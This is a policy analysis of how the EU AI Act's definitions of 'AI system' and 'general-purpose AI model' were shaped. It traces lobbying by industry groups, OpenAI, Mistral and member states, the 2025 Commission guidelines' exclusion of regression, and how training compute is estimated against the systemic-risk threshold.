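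The digital rights groups AlgorithmWatch and Access Now argued for a broad definition in AlgorithmWatch's *EU policy makers*. They pointed out that public authorities use simple automated systems to manage welfare payments and unemployment training, and companies use them to score creditworthiness. A person who loses a benefit is harmed just as much whether the software used a neural network or a short formula. The groups therefore wanted the law to depend on a system's effect on people rather than its technology.

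Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, gave the fullest version of this argument. They noted that researchers had found racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. To the person affected, they argued, a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network if nobody explains the result. They also argued that a narrow definition would encourage companies to choose a technique that the law did not cover, even if it worked less well. A developer could train a machine learning model and then translate it into step-by-step code that might be hard to distinguish from traditional software.

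A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a formula in a spreadsheet,

score = 3 × years of experience + 5 × test result.

If a statistical program chose the numbers 3 and 5 by analysing past hires, the formula is a simple form of machine learning, produced by a statistical method. If a manager chose them, it is a handwritten rule. The spreadsheet and the ranking are identical in both cases. Under the Commission's proposal, the statistical version would have been an AI system with a high-risk use. Under the Council's 2022 text, the employer could have argued that it was not AI, and a regulator would have had to investigate where the numbers came from.

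The spreadsheet objection is weaker than it sounds because, as Renda and Engler point out, the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk uses, even for systems that meet the definition. They cite a Commission estimate that these make up less than 10% of AI systems. Even the 2021 wording would have imposed almost no duties for a spreadsheet that adds up a department's budget, though it would have imposed many for one that ranks job applicants, as advocates of a broad definition wanted.

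Both sides said their approach would give companies more legal certainty. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a wide definition would force companies to check software that nobody had thought of as AI. Renda and Engler replied that a narrow one would cause endless disputes about products that combine several techniques. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, shared their worry. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes her as saying that the Council's wording made it "way too easy to argue at length in court" that a system was not covered.

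The argument about evasion is the strongest one for a broad definition, partly because the European AI Forum, whose members the law would regulate, had also made it. Neither side showed how many companies would change technique to escape the Act. Renda and Engler proposed a compromise in which the EU would adopt a broad definition, perhaps the OECD's, and an EU AI Office would work with regulators in each sector to decide which techniques pose a high risk in which settings. The EU eventually adopted something close to the first half of this proposal.

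### Parliament's version and the final text

Parliament chose a definition without a list of techniques. By September 2023, according to Morgan Lewis, its text covered a "machine-based system" that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and can, for "explicit or implicit objectives", generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". Parliament was trying to match the OECD's definition, and it also drew on NIST's, which was adapted from the OECD's. Parliament's text did not include the word "infers".

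The final Article 3(1) is nearly identical to the definition that the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023, a month before the negotiators in Brussels reached agreement. But several of the phrases they share had appeared in EU drafts first.

| Words in the final Article 3(1) | First EU draft to define AI with them | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Parliament, 2023 | 2019 |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Parliament, 2023 | 2019 |
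| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | final text only | 2023, similar |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Parliament, 2023 | 2023 |
| "infers, from the input it receives" | Council, 2021, "infers" only | 2023 |
| "content", as a kind of output | Commission, 2021 | 2023 |
| "physical or virtual environments" | Parliament, 2023 | 2023 |

Morgan Lewis published Parliament's wording about six weeks before the OECD adopted its revised definition. Either the OECD borrowed from Parliament or both worked from shared drafts, which is plausible because many EU governments belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work. This makes developers' influence harder to trace, because a company that persuaded a government in Brussels could have affected the OECD's text without approaching the OECD.

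Recital 12, which explains the definition, keeps the Council's narrower approach. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It describes the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI, and says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". It also names two groups of techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

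In the spreadsheet example, the recital gives a regulator a better argument than the Council's text did. Under the recital, inference includes the capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which can happen while a system is being built. A formula whose numbers came from past hires might therefore count as AI even if it now looks like a handwritten rule, although the manager's own formula almost certainly would not.

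The recital is less helpful with expert systems. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) describes MYCIN, a 1972 program that used rules encoded from doctors' knowledge to diagnose illnesses from blood tests at least as accurately as human doctors. Because people supplied all of MYCIN's knowledge, a company selling a similar program could argue that natural persons alone had defined its rules and that the recital therefore excludes it. A regulator could reply that the program reasons from encoded knowledge, which the same recital counts as inference.

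### Which requests succeeded

| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remove statistical, search or optimisation methods from the list | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, DIGITALEUROPE; Bitkom for statistics only | Mostly adopted: the list is gone, and Recital 12 does not name these methods, though it does not exclude them by name |
| Remove inference and deductive engines | Bitkom | Refused: Recital 12 keeps logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
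| Mention autonomy in the definition | U.S. Chamber of Commerce; Bitkom was considering it | Adopted |
| Cover only techniques that may pose a high risk | DIGITALEUROPE | Refused |
| Cover only software that is "genuinely AI" | BSA | Partly adopted: Recital 12 separates AI from simpler traditional software |
| Extend the rules to other technology with equivalent effect | European AI Forum | Refused |
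| Use the term "deployer" | BSA, Microsoft | Adopted |

The match on autonomy is weak evidence that the Chamber influenced the definition, because the word was already in the Commission's 2018 definition, the OECD's 2019 definition and a recital of the 2021 proposal. The Council dropped "human-defined" ten months after Bitkom's footnote about objectives that no human defines, but Bitkom had not formally asked for that change, and the OECD gave its own technical reasons for making the same one.

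Industry most likely influenced the removal of statistical, search and optimisation methods. Several trade bodies asked for it, and the Council's 2022 text did almost exactly what they wanted by dropping part (c) and keeping the rest, but the final Act's definition is broader than most of them had hoped. The term "deployer" also clearly matches what industry asked for, though BSA described it as already common.

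### What the lobbying records show

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, published Schyns's report in February 2023. It draws on documents obtained through freedom of information requests and on about a dozen interviews. By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations held 56% of them. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

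These numbers show that companies had access, but they provide very little evidence about its effect on the definition. The count includes any meeting whose description mentioned AI. Most of the documents that Schyns quotes concern general-purpose AI, which companies wanted the Act to leave out. Parliament, where Google held those 28 meetings, wrote a broader definition than the Council did. The figures are also incomplete, because most members did not have to report their meetings.

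A record of lobbying would be most useful for the Council, which wrote the narrowest drafts, but its diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. Schyns did find minutes of an October 2021 meeting, seven weeks before the Council's first compromise text, at which Facebook told the Commission that it was in touch with member states about the Act. Schyns quotes nothing from the minutes about the definition.

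In a September 2022 paper, the US government told the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that the definition was "over-inclusive". The Council dropped part (c) of the definition two months later. The timing is consistent with US influence, and Schyns notes that the paper's concerns matched those of Silicon Valley companies. But the Council had already narrowed the definition ten months before the paper arrived, and several European trade bodies had made the same complaint in 2021. The paper may have strengthened a position that member states already held.

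Schyns also points out that nine of the High-Level Expert Group's academics and civil society representatives had financial ties to large technology companies. Andrea Renda, for example, held a chair funded by Google at the College of Europe while he served in the group. The concern is legitimate, but on the definition of AI, at least, the funding did not determine the advice. Renda later co-wrote the leading argument for a broad definition, even though Google had complained that the EU's definition was too broad.

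### Member states and the wish for one international text

Governments had their own reasons to narrow the definition. Morgan Lewis reports that member states feared the Act would cover traditional software. Governments also use such software, including the welfare systems that worried AlgorithmWatch, so a broad definition would have given their agencies more duties. No published document shows that wanting to avoid these duties affected the drafting, but it would explain the Council's position even without lobbying.

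The member states also commented on the proposal in writing. The Council's secretariat circulated Denmark's comments on Articles 1 to 29 to other delegations on 3 November 2021, less than four weeks before the first compromise text, in a working paper titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2021). Another set of comments in the Council included the objection that the word "software" might leave out AI built purely in hardware. The final wording, "machine-based system", solves that problem, though it too came from the OECD.

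The wish for one international definition best explains the wording of Article 3(1). Recital 12 gives this reason, saying that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". Renda and Engler had argued that the EU needed such alignment if it wanted other countries to follow its rules. Alignment was also a practical way to settle the dispute, because Parliament could accept the OECD's broad structure while the Council kept "infers" in the article and its exclusion of handwritten rules in the recital.

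Companies gained from this too. By October 2024, BSA (2024) was asking the Commission to keep its interpretation of the definition in line with the OECD's. The evidence that developers influenced the EU definition therefore goes as far as requests and some matches, the second and third of the four kinds. It does not show that the text would have been different without the requests, because member states' concerns and the OECD's wording can explain most of the same changes.

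### Later amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the AI omnibus, mainly to delay the requirements for high-risk systems and simplify compliance. In a February 2026 paper, DIGITALEUROPE called the proposal "a necessary pause". The proposal would add definitions of small and mid-sized companies to Article 3 but would not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), so the 2024 wording very probably still applies in December 2026. A delay also makes the definition less important in the short term, because a company whose product counts as a high-risk AI system has longer to prepare.

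## The consultation behind the Commission's guidelines of 2025

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying the definition of an AI system. The Commission released them on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them on 29 July. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) goes through Article 3(1) phrase by phrase and describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition.

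The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Until it does, most regulators and companies will use the guidelines to decide what the Act covers. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, the EU's insurance regulator cited the guidelines' passage on regression in a formal opinion. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), German banks and insurers say they have based investment and compliance decisions on the guidelines. A company that concludes from the guidelines that its product is not AI will probably not test or document it as the Act requires, even if a court would later disagree.

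### Who replied

The Commission's AI Office ran a consultation from 13 November to 11 December 2024, covering both the definition and the practices that the Act bans. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank, analysed the replies under a contract with the Commission. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) gives these shares:

| Respondent | Share of replies |
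|---|---|
| Other industry organisations | 20.9% |
| Providers of AI systems | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% |
| Others | 13.3% |
| Deployers of AI systems | 11.2% |
| Academia | 10.7% |
| Public authorities | 8.09% |
| Citizens | 5.74% |

Industry organisations, providers and deployers together sent 47.2% of the nearly 400 replies, the largest share. *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, describes this as "the majority", although it is less than half.

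The 47.2% is also a poor measure of how much developers took part. It includes deployers, many of which may only use software that other companies built, and only 15.1% of respondents called themselves providers. But about 18% of respondents answered on behalf of other organisations, so a single reply from a trade association could represent hundreds of companies.

Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much each part of the definition needed clarifying. The phrase about inferring outputs from inputs got the top rating from 142 of them, and "a machine-based system" got the lowest from 125. Many wrote that the definition might cover rule-based software and basic statistics by accident. Others worried that developers would relabel AI systems as traditional software to escape the Act.

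The questionnaire favoured exclusions. AIOTI's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), one of the published replies, reproduces the questions. In the second, the AI Office asked for examples of software that the definition does not cover, and noted that logistic regression in particular had raised doubts. It did not ask for examples of simple software that the definition should cover. Digital rights groups objected to this in an open letter, EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, and complained that the AI Office had not published a draft for comment. The AI Office's questions therefore partly explain the many requests for exclusions.

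### What respondents wanted left out

AIOTI, an association that promotes AI and connected devices in European business, proposed the longest list of exclusions of the three replies examined most closely here. It wanted to exclude linear and logistic regression, simple decision trees (series of yes-or-no questions that a program chooses from data), software that follows manually configured rules, and all software that does not use machine learning. It also argued that algorithms that do not adapt or learn after deployment should not count as AI. Taken literally, this would exclude a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after release. AIOTI made a better point about products that contain AI when it argued that installing ChatGPT on a laptop does not turn the laptop into an AI system.

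ACT, a trade association for small app developers, claimed in its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024) that the Act's definition "omits little to no software". It asked the Commission to name ordinary functions, such as memory management and file management, as out of scope, but did not mention any statistical technique. It also wanted to replace vague words, including "may" and "infers", with terms such as "is intended to". The Commission could not have replaced those words through guidelines, because they are in the Act itself.

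The Actuarial Association of Europe, or AAE, represents people who calculate insurance and pension risks. It asked the Commission to leave out:

- generalised linear models, a family of formulas that includes linear and logistic regression and that insurers use to set prices;
- the chain ladder method, which estimates future claims from how claims grew in past years;
- experience rating, which adjusts a price using a fixed formula;
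- asset-liability models, which test an insurer's finances against predefined scenarios;
- mortality tables.

The actuaries mainly argued that people calibrate these tools and the tools then stay fixed. They also suggested that a system might not influence its environment enough to need regulating if it only makes recommendations to a person. This second argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs.

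Banks and investment firms wanted much the same exclusions. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2024) argued that regression and decision trees count as "basic data processing", a phrase from Recital 12 of the Act. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2024) went much further. By its own summary, it asked the Commission to exclude supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Many of the products the Act was written to regulate work this way, including systems that learn from past hiring decisions.

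Some respondents wanted a broader reading. CAIDP Europe, a policy research group, argued that the Act should cover even systems with no autonomy. The groups behind the EDRi letter asked the Commission to state that the Act covers comparatively simple systems. They cited SyRI, a Dutch system that appeared simple and explainable but, they wrote, had devastating effects on people's lives.

### The four exclusions

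The Commission's first exclusion covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up an established physics simulation. One of its examples is a weather model in which machine learning approximates the behaviour of clouds. The Commission also mentions linear and logistic regression in this passage.

The second is basic data processing, meaning software that follows fixed instructions from people. It includes databases that filter customers by purchase, standard spreadsheets without AI features, and dashboards that display sales figures without recommending anything.

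The third is classical heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions without having learned from data.

The fourth excluded category is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission accepts that some of these systems technically use machine learning, but it excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance.

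| Request | Who made it | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude linear and logistic regression | AIOTI, AFME, AAE; IIF for linear regression | Apparently granted, but the wording is ambiguous |
| Exclude decision trees | AIOTI, AFME | Not mentioned |
| Exclude supervised machine learning | IIF | Refused: listed as an AI technique |
| Exclude techniques that stay fixed after deployment | AIOTI | Refused: a system need not adapt to count as AI |
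| Exclude software that runs on hand-configured rules | AIOTI | Granted for fixed instructions, refused for expert systems |
| Exclude chain ladder, experience rating, asset-liability models and mortality tables | AAE | Not named; the simplest probably count as basic data processing |
| Exclude systems that only make recommendations to a person | AAE | Refused: recommendations count as outputs |
| Name memory and file management as out of scope | ACT | Not named, but almost certainly basic data processing |
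| Cover systems with no autonomy | CAIDP Europe | Refused: some autonomy is necessary |
| Keep comparatively simple systems in scope | EDRi | Mostly refused |

The broadest requests failed. Of the requests that succeeded, the one about regression matters most, because banks and insurers use regression to make decisions about people.

### Three tools compared

Suppose a bank uses three tools. The first is a spreadsheet that adds up the month's loans. The second is a credit score that uses logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It might calculate

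z = −1 + 4 × (share of income spent on debt) − 0.5 × (years in current job)

and then

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For an applicant who spends half of their income on debt and has been in the same job for four years, z = −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, and the probability of default is about 27%. A program, rather than anyone at the bank, set the numbers −1, 4 and −0.5 by finding the values that best fitted the bank's records of past loans.

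The third tool applies rules that a manager wrote, such as "refuse anyone who spends more than 40% of their income on debt".

| Tool | 2021 proposal | Final Act | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet total | Almost certainly not AI: addition is not a listed technique | Not AI: it does not infer | Not AI: basic data processing |
| Logistic-regression credit score | AI: the list included machine learning and statistical approaches | Probably AI: a program derived the formula from data | Apparently not AI, though this is disputed |
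| Manager's rules | Arguable: the list included logic-based approaches and expert systems | Almost certainly not AI: people alone defined the rules | Not AI, unless the tool reasons from the rules as an expert system does |

The guidelines clearly exclude the spreadsheet, which should reassure companies that feared the Act would cover everyday office software. They are also fairly clear about the manager's rules. If the bank replaced those rules with a program that combined hundreds of facts and rules from experienced lenders to reach its own conclusions, it would have an expert system. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, which suggests that a program like MYCIN is covered. But it later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the ones it counts as AI.

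The credit score is the hardest of the three cases, and it matters most because the Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank's program derived a formula from data. Under Recital 12, that counts as inference, which goes beyond basic data processing. In the guidelines, however, the Commission writes that regression models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

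The Irish Council for Civil Liberties believes that the credit score is still covered. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that the passage excludes systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and mentions regression only in that context. On this reading, the Act does not cover a tool that makes regression run faster, but it does cover a regression that helps decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment.

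This reading fits the Act better, but it is probably not what the Commission meant. The AI Office had singled out logistic regression in its questionnaire as a method whose status it needed to settle, and banks had asked about it because of credit scoring. But a court would start from the Act and could easily agree with the ICCL.

### The Commission's reasons and the criticism

The Commission gives three main reasons for its exclusions. Some systems can infer only narrowly because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. A method may also count as basic data processing if its use has been established for many years. Other systems perform no better than a simple statistical rule.

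None of these reasons separates AI from other software on technical grounds. A logistic regression is mathematically the same as a neural network with a single unit, so the difference between the bank's credit score and a large network is size. A threshold could still be useful, and CEPS recommended one based on a model's complexity and ability to learn. But the Commission did not say how complex a model must be.

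The test of long use is the weakest. The ICCL calls it "bizarre", since a method's age does not affect whether it infers. The test also conflicts with the Commission's own example of early expert systems, which date from the 1970s and still count as AI.

The performance test also has odd results. Read literally, it would exclude a neural network that predicts no better than an average. A company could then argue that its product is not AI because it works badly, although an inaccurate credit score can do more harm than an accurate one. In *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, written for a Dutch IT company, Friso Spinhoven (2025) similarly warns that providers may try to avoid their duties by claiming that a model is too simple to be AI.

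The first reason is hard to reconcile with the definition, under which a system "may" adapt after deployment. The Commission acknowledges that adaptation is optional, yet treats a limited ability to adjust as grounds for exclusion. The guidelines are also inconsistent about search and optimisation methods. The Commission lists these methods as AI techniques, but the chess program it excludes works by searching. The OECD, by contrast, treats the chess computer Deep Blue as AI.

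Lawyers who advise companies also noticed these problems. Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, found no "obvious underlying logic" to the examples of what does and does not count as AI, though it expected companies to welcome the passage on regression.

The German banks and insurers offer a better defence of excluding regression. They argue that anyone can trace how each variable affects the score, that the same inputs always produce the same result, and that financial regulators already require banks to validate their models. These are good reasons to regulate regression lightly, but they do not show that it isn't AI, and a transparent formula can still treat applicants unfairly. The German committee also concedes that regression can be part of an AI system when a larger system keeps retraining it or generates new variables for it.

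### How the Commission changed its position on regression

Financial companies began asking for this exclusion before the Act was final. The European Banking Federation's undated *Joint Statement* asked legislators for a recital that would distinguish AI from traditional techniques "used in isolation". The federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) added that the European Central Bank did not consider simple regression models risky when people supervise them. The final recital does not contain the distinction the companies wanted.

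The Commission at first took the opposite view. On 5 December 2024, six days before the consultation closed, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* that the Commission had told member states' representatives it considered these techniques to be AI. Two months later, the Commission published guidelines that appear to exclude them. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that it had done so "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks".

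This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the drafting history of Article 3(1), because it includes the Commission's position before the consultation ended. The reasoning matches as well as the result. AFME had argued that regression was basic data processing, and the Commission then said the same. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, claims that it and other financial groups "successfully contributed" to a narrower interpretation. The dates support this claim, although Leaseurope has an interest in making it to its members.

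The Commission's earlier view is known only from a journalist's report, and the Commission has not explained why it changed its mind. It also consulted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, and some governments may have shared the banks' concerns. The European Central Bank's view would have mattered even if no bank had lobbied. The phrase "basic data processing" was already in the recital, so the Commission did not need AFME to suggest it.

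Banks and insurers most clearly got what they wanted, though they are not typical AI developers. They often build their own scoring models, which can make them providers under the Act, but they mainly wanted to protect methods they had used for decades. Chatbot companies had little to gain from the exclusion, since no one could plausibly describe their products as simple regression.

### Since July 2025

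The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since it adopted them in July 2025. The exclusions kept the wording of the February version (European Commission, 2025), so the formal adoption did not answer the Commission's critics either. *EU guidelines on the definition of AI*, published on the Dutch legal site recht.nl, notes that the guidelines are meant to evolve with experience.

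In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee wrote that it had seen "indications" that the AI Office might extend its interpretation to common statistical methods, and asked the Commission to confirm that these methods were excluded. In June the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), still treated the July 2025 text as current and complained that it did not settle whether regression counts as AI. The same month, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reported that financial companies still had trouble working out which of their systems were AI.

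According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank proposed instead, in a 2026 opinion, that credit scoring with linear or logistic regression should generally not count as high-risk. This would spare banks most of the Act's duties without anyone having to claim that a model fitted to data does not learn from it. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, would prefer the Act itself to exclude regression from the definition of AI.

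The EU has more time to decide than it planned. Forvis Mazars' *Artificial intelligence in the EU financial sector* describes a proposal in the AI omnibus to move the high-risk duties for credit checks from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it is now expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

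## How the EU came to define general-purpose AI models

Chatbot developers had more at stake in the part of the AI Act that regulates general-purpose AI models than in the guidelines on AI systems. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The few companies that make the largest ones advised the EU both directly and through trade associations.

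### A category missing from the 2021 proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission saw no need to define it, "as only high-risk use is regulated". The proposal depended on every AI system having an intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, from which a regulator could judge the risk. But a large language model has no single purpose, since the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants.

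The category entered the Act through the Council's first compromise text, in November 2021. That text mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them. Selling one would not by itself have brought it under the Act. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed giving the developers duties of their own. They would have had to check their systems against requirements less strict than those for high-risk systems. The Commission now supported including the category, but the minutes of a May 2022 meeting record some member states insisting that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI at all.

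Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers of general-purpose AI. In a July 2022 paper, it argued that these systems are not in themselves high-risk, and that their developers would find the Act's rules on data governance and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt a system for a high-risk task. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the Council's next chair, that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer cannot meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool is for.

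This argument is partly right. Nobody can test how accurately a model ranks nurses, for example, without knowing that a hospital will use it that way. But a small recruitment company that builds a product on Google's model can't inspect the training data for bias, because only Google has it. If the Act had regulated only the recruitment company, it would have required checks that the company couldn't make.

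Smaller companies therefore had different interests from the largest developers, though some lobbying made this harder to see. BSA, which Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter in September 2022 urging the EU to reject the proposals. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small businesses. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it said it forms its positions with its member associations.

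The US government sided with the companies in the paper it sent to the Czech government. It warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible", as quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Google had used similar words in July, but the phrase is too common to show that one borrowed from the other.

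In December 2022 the Council postponed the decision. Under its text, the Commission would study the question, consult the public and later adopt a separate act adapting the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI. Schyns estimated that this would take at least a year and a half. The companies had wanted no rules, so the delay gave them part of what they asked for. Member states' opposition to the French proposal in May would also explain the delay.

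### OpenAI's white paper and Parliament's text

OpenAI sent its requests to Commission and Council officials in a seven-page white paper in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in TIME and, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared it with the text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That text was Parliament's position for its negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

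OpenAI staff had already met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the OpenAI staff worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An official who knew about the meeting complained to Perrigo that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The white paper was much more specific and in places proposed replacement wording.

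The French text exempted a developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected most strongly to this exception, pointing out that it would reward a company for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting developers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The criticism was sound, and the proposed replacement would also have suited OpenAI, which said in the same paper that it already did these things.

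A draft report in Parliament would have classed AI systems as high-risk if they produced certain realistic audio and video, or text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI warned that this could cover GPT-3, its language model at the time, and the image generator DALL·E, whatever people used them for. It suggested relying instead on the Act's existing duty to label artificial content.

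OpenAI also agreed that software that decides whom to hire should count as high-risk, but argued that software that helps a recruiter write a job description should not. It made the same distinction between grading students and drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit. It also asked to be able to release safety improvements without a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale.

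| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Adopted, but with separate duties for "foundation models" |
| Exempt developers that rule out high-risk uses and work against misuse | Superseded by those separate duties |
| Drop the high-risk category for realistic generated content | Adopted |
| Limit high-risk uses in hiring and education to those with a material effect on people | Largely adopted, according to Daniel Leufer of Access Now |
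| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | Perrigo reports no matching change |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" on generated content. Leufer thought OpenAI was effectively asking in the paper to regulate itself. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI requested and of where those requests match the EU's text, but weaker evidence that OpenAI influenced that text. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while the matches are with Parliament's version. Google and Microsoft had also argued against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the paper and Parliament's vote, which made general-purpose AI far more prominent and gave members their own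 reasons to rethink the rules.

Parliament also added duties that OpenAI's paper had not proposed. Developers of foundation models, powerful models trained on large amounts of data, would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category. Researchers at Stanford University had coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, but its use shifted the law's focus from the system to the model, the part that companies like OpenAI make.

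### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

In November 2023, as negotiators were trying to finish the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have published information about their models and, at least at first, faced no penalties for breaking the code.

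Mistral AI, a developer founded in Paris earlier that year, was the company most closely associated with the French position. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, publicly criticised Parliament's approach. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate applications, not the models underneath them. He compared models to programming languages, which nobody regulates just because people can use them to write harmful software. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, took a similar position.

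Mensch's comparison of AI models to programming languages is weaker than it looks, because a trained model can already answer a question about making a weapon, while a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program in it. His broader point, that the harm depends on the use, is the same one Google and Microsoft made in 2022.

Mistral clearly had access, and its position matched the French government's. This does not show that the company changed the government's mind, because France had its own reason to protect one of the few European companies able to compete with American developers. France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, a year before Mistral existed. France's later change of position is better evidence of Mistral's influence than a consistent position would have been, but the government could have changed its mind simply because France now had a developer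 to protect.

The three governments did not get what they wanted, because the agreement of December 2023 included binding rules for models, backed by fines. It also let developers use codes of practice to show compliance, and exempted many open-source models from some documentation duties. Mistral, which released some of its models openly, stood to gain from this exemption, as did many other developers and researchers who had asked for one. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The partnership embarrassed politicians who had defended lighter rules as a way to keep Europe independent of American companies, but it does not show that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying.

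### The definition in Article 3(63)

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other systems or applications. The definition applies whether the developer offers the model as a download or only through an online service. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

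The Act does not define "AI model". Sun and colleagues criticise laws that define general-purpose models without first clearly defining "AI model". Recital 97 explains only that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, including documenting the model for companies that build on it, having a policy for complying with copyright law, and publishing a summary of the training content. The documentation partly solves the recruitment company's problem. The company still can't inspect the training data, but it should at least learn what the model can and cannot do.

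Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A model falls into this group if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

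A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is exceptional, but must supply the evidence. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it regards safeguards as something the provider is required to have anyway. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

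When negotiators agreed on 10^25, the Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. An American executive order of October 2023 had set its threshold for reporting duties ten times higher, at 10^26. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies tried to raise the EU's thresholds. Even if they did, the EU's final threshold was still stricter than the American one.

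### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. For most large language models, a simple estimate is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are mainly the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

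A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

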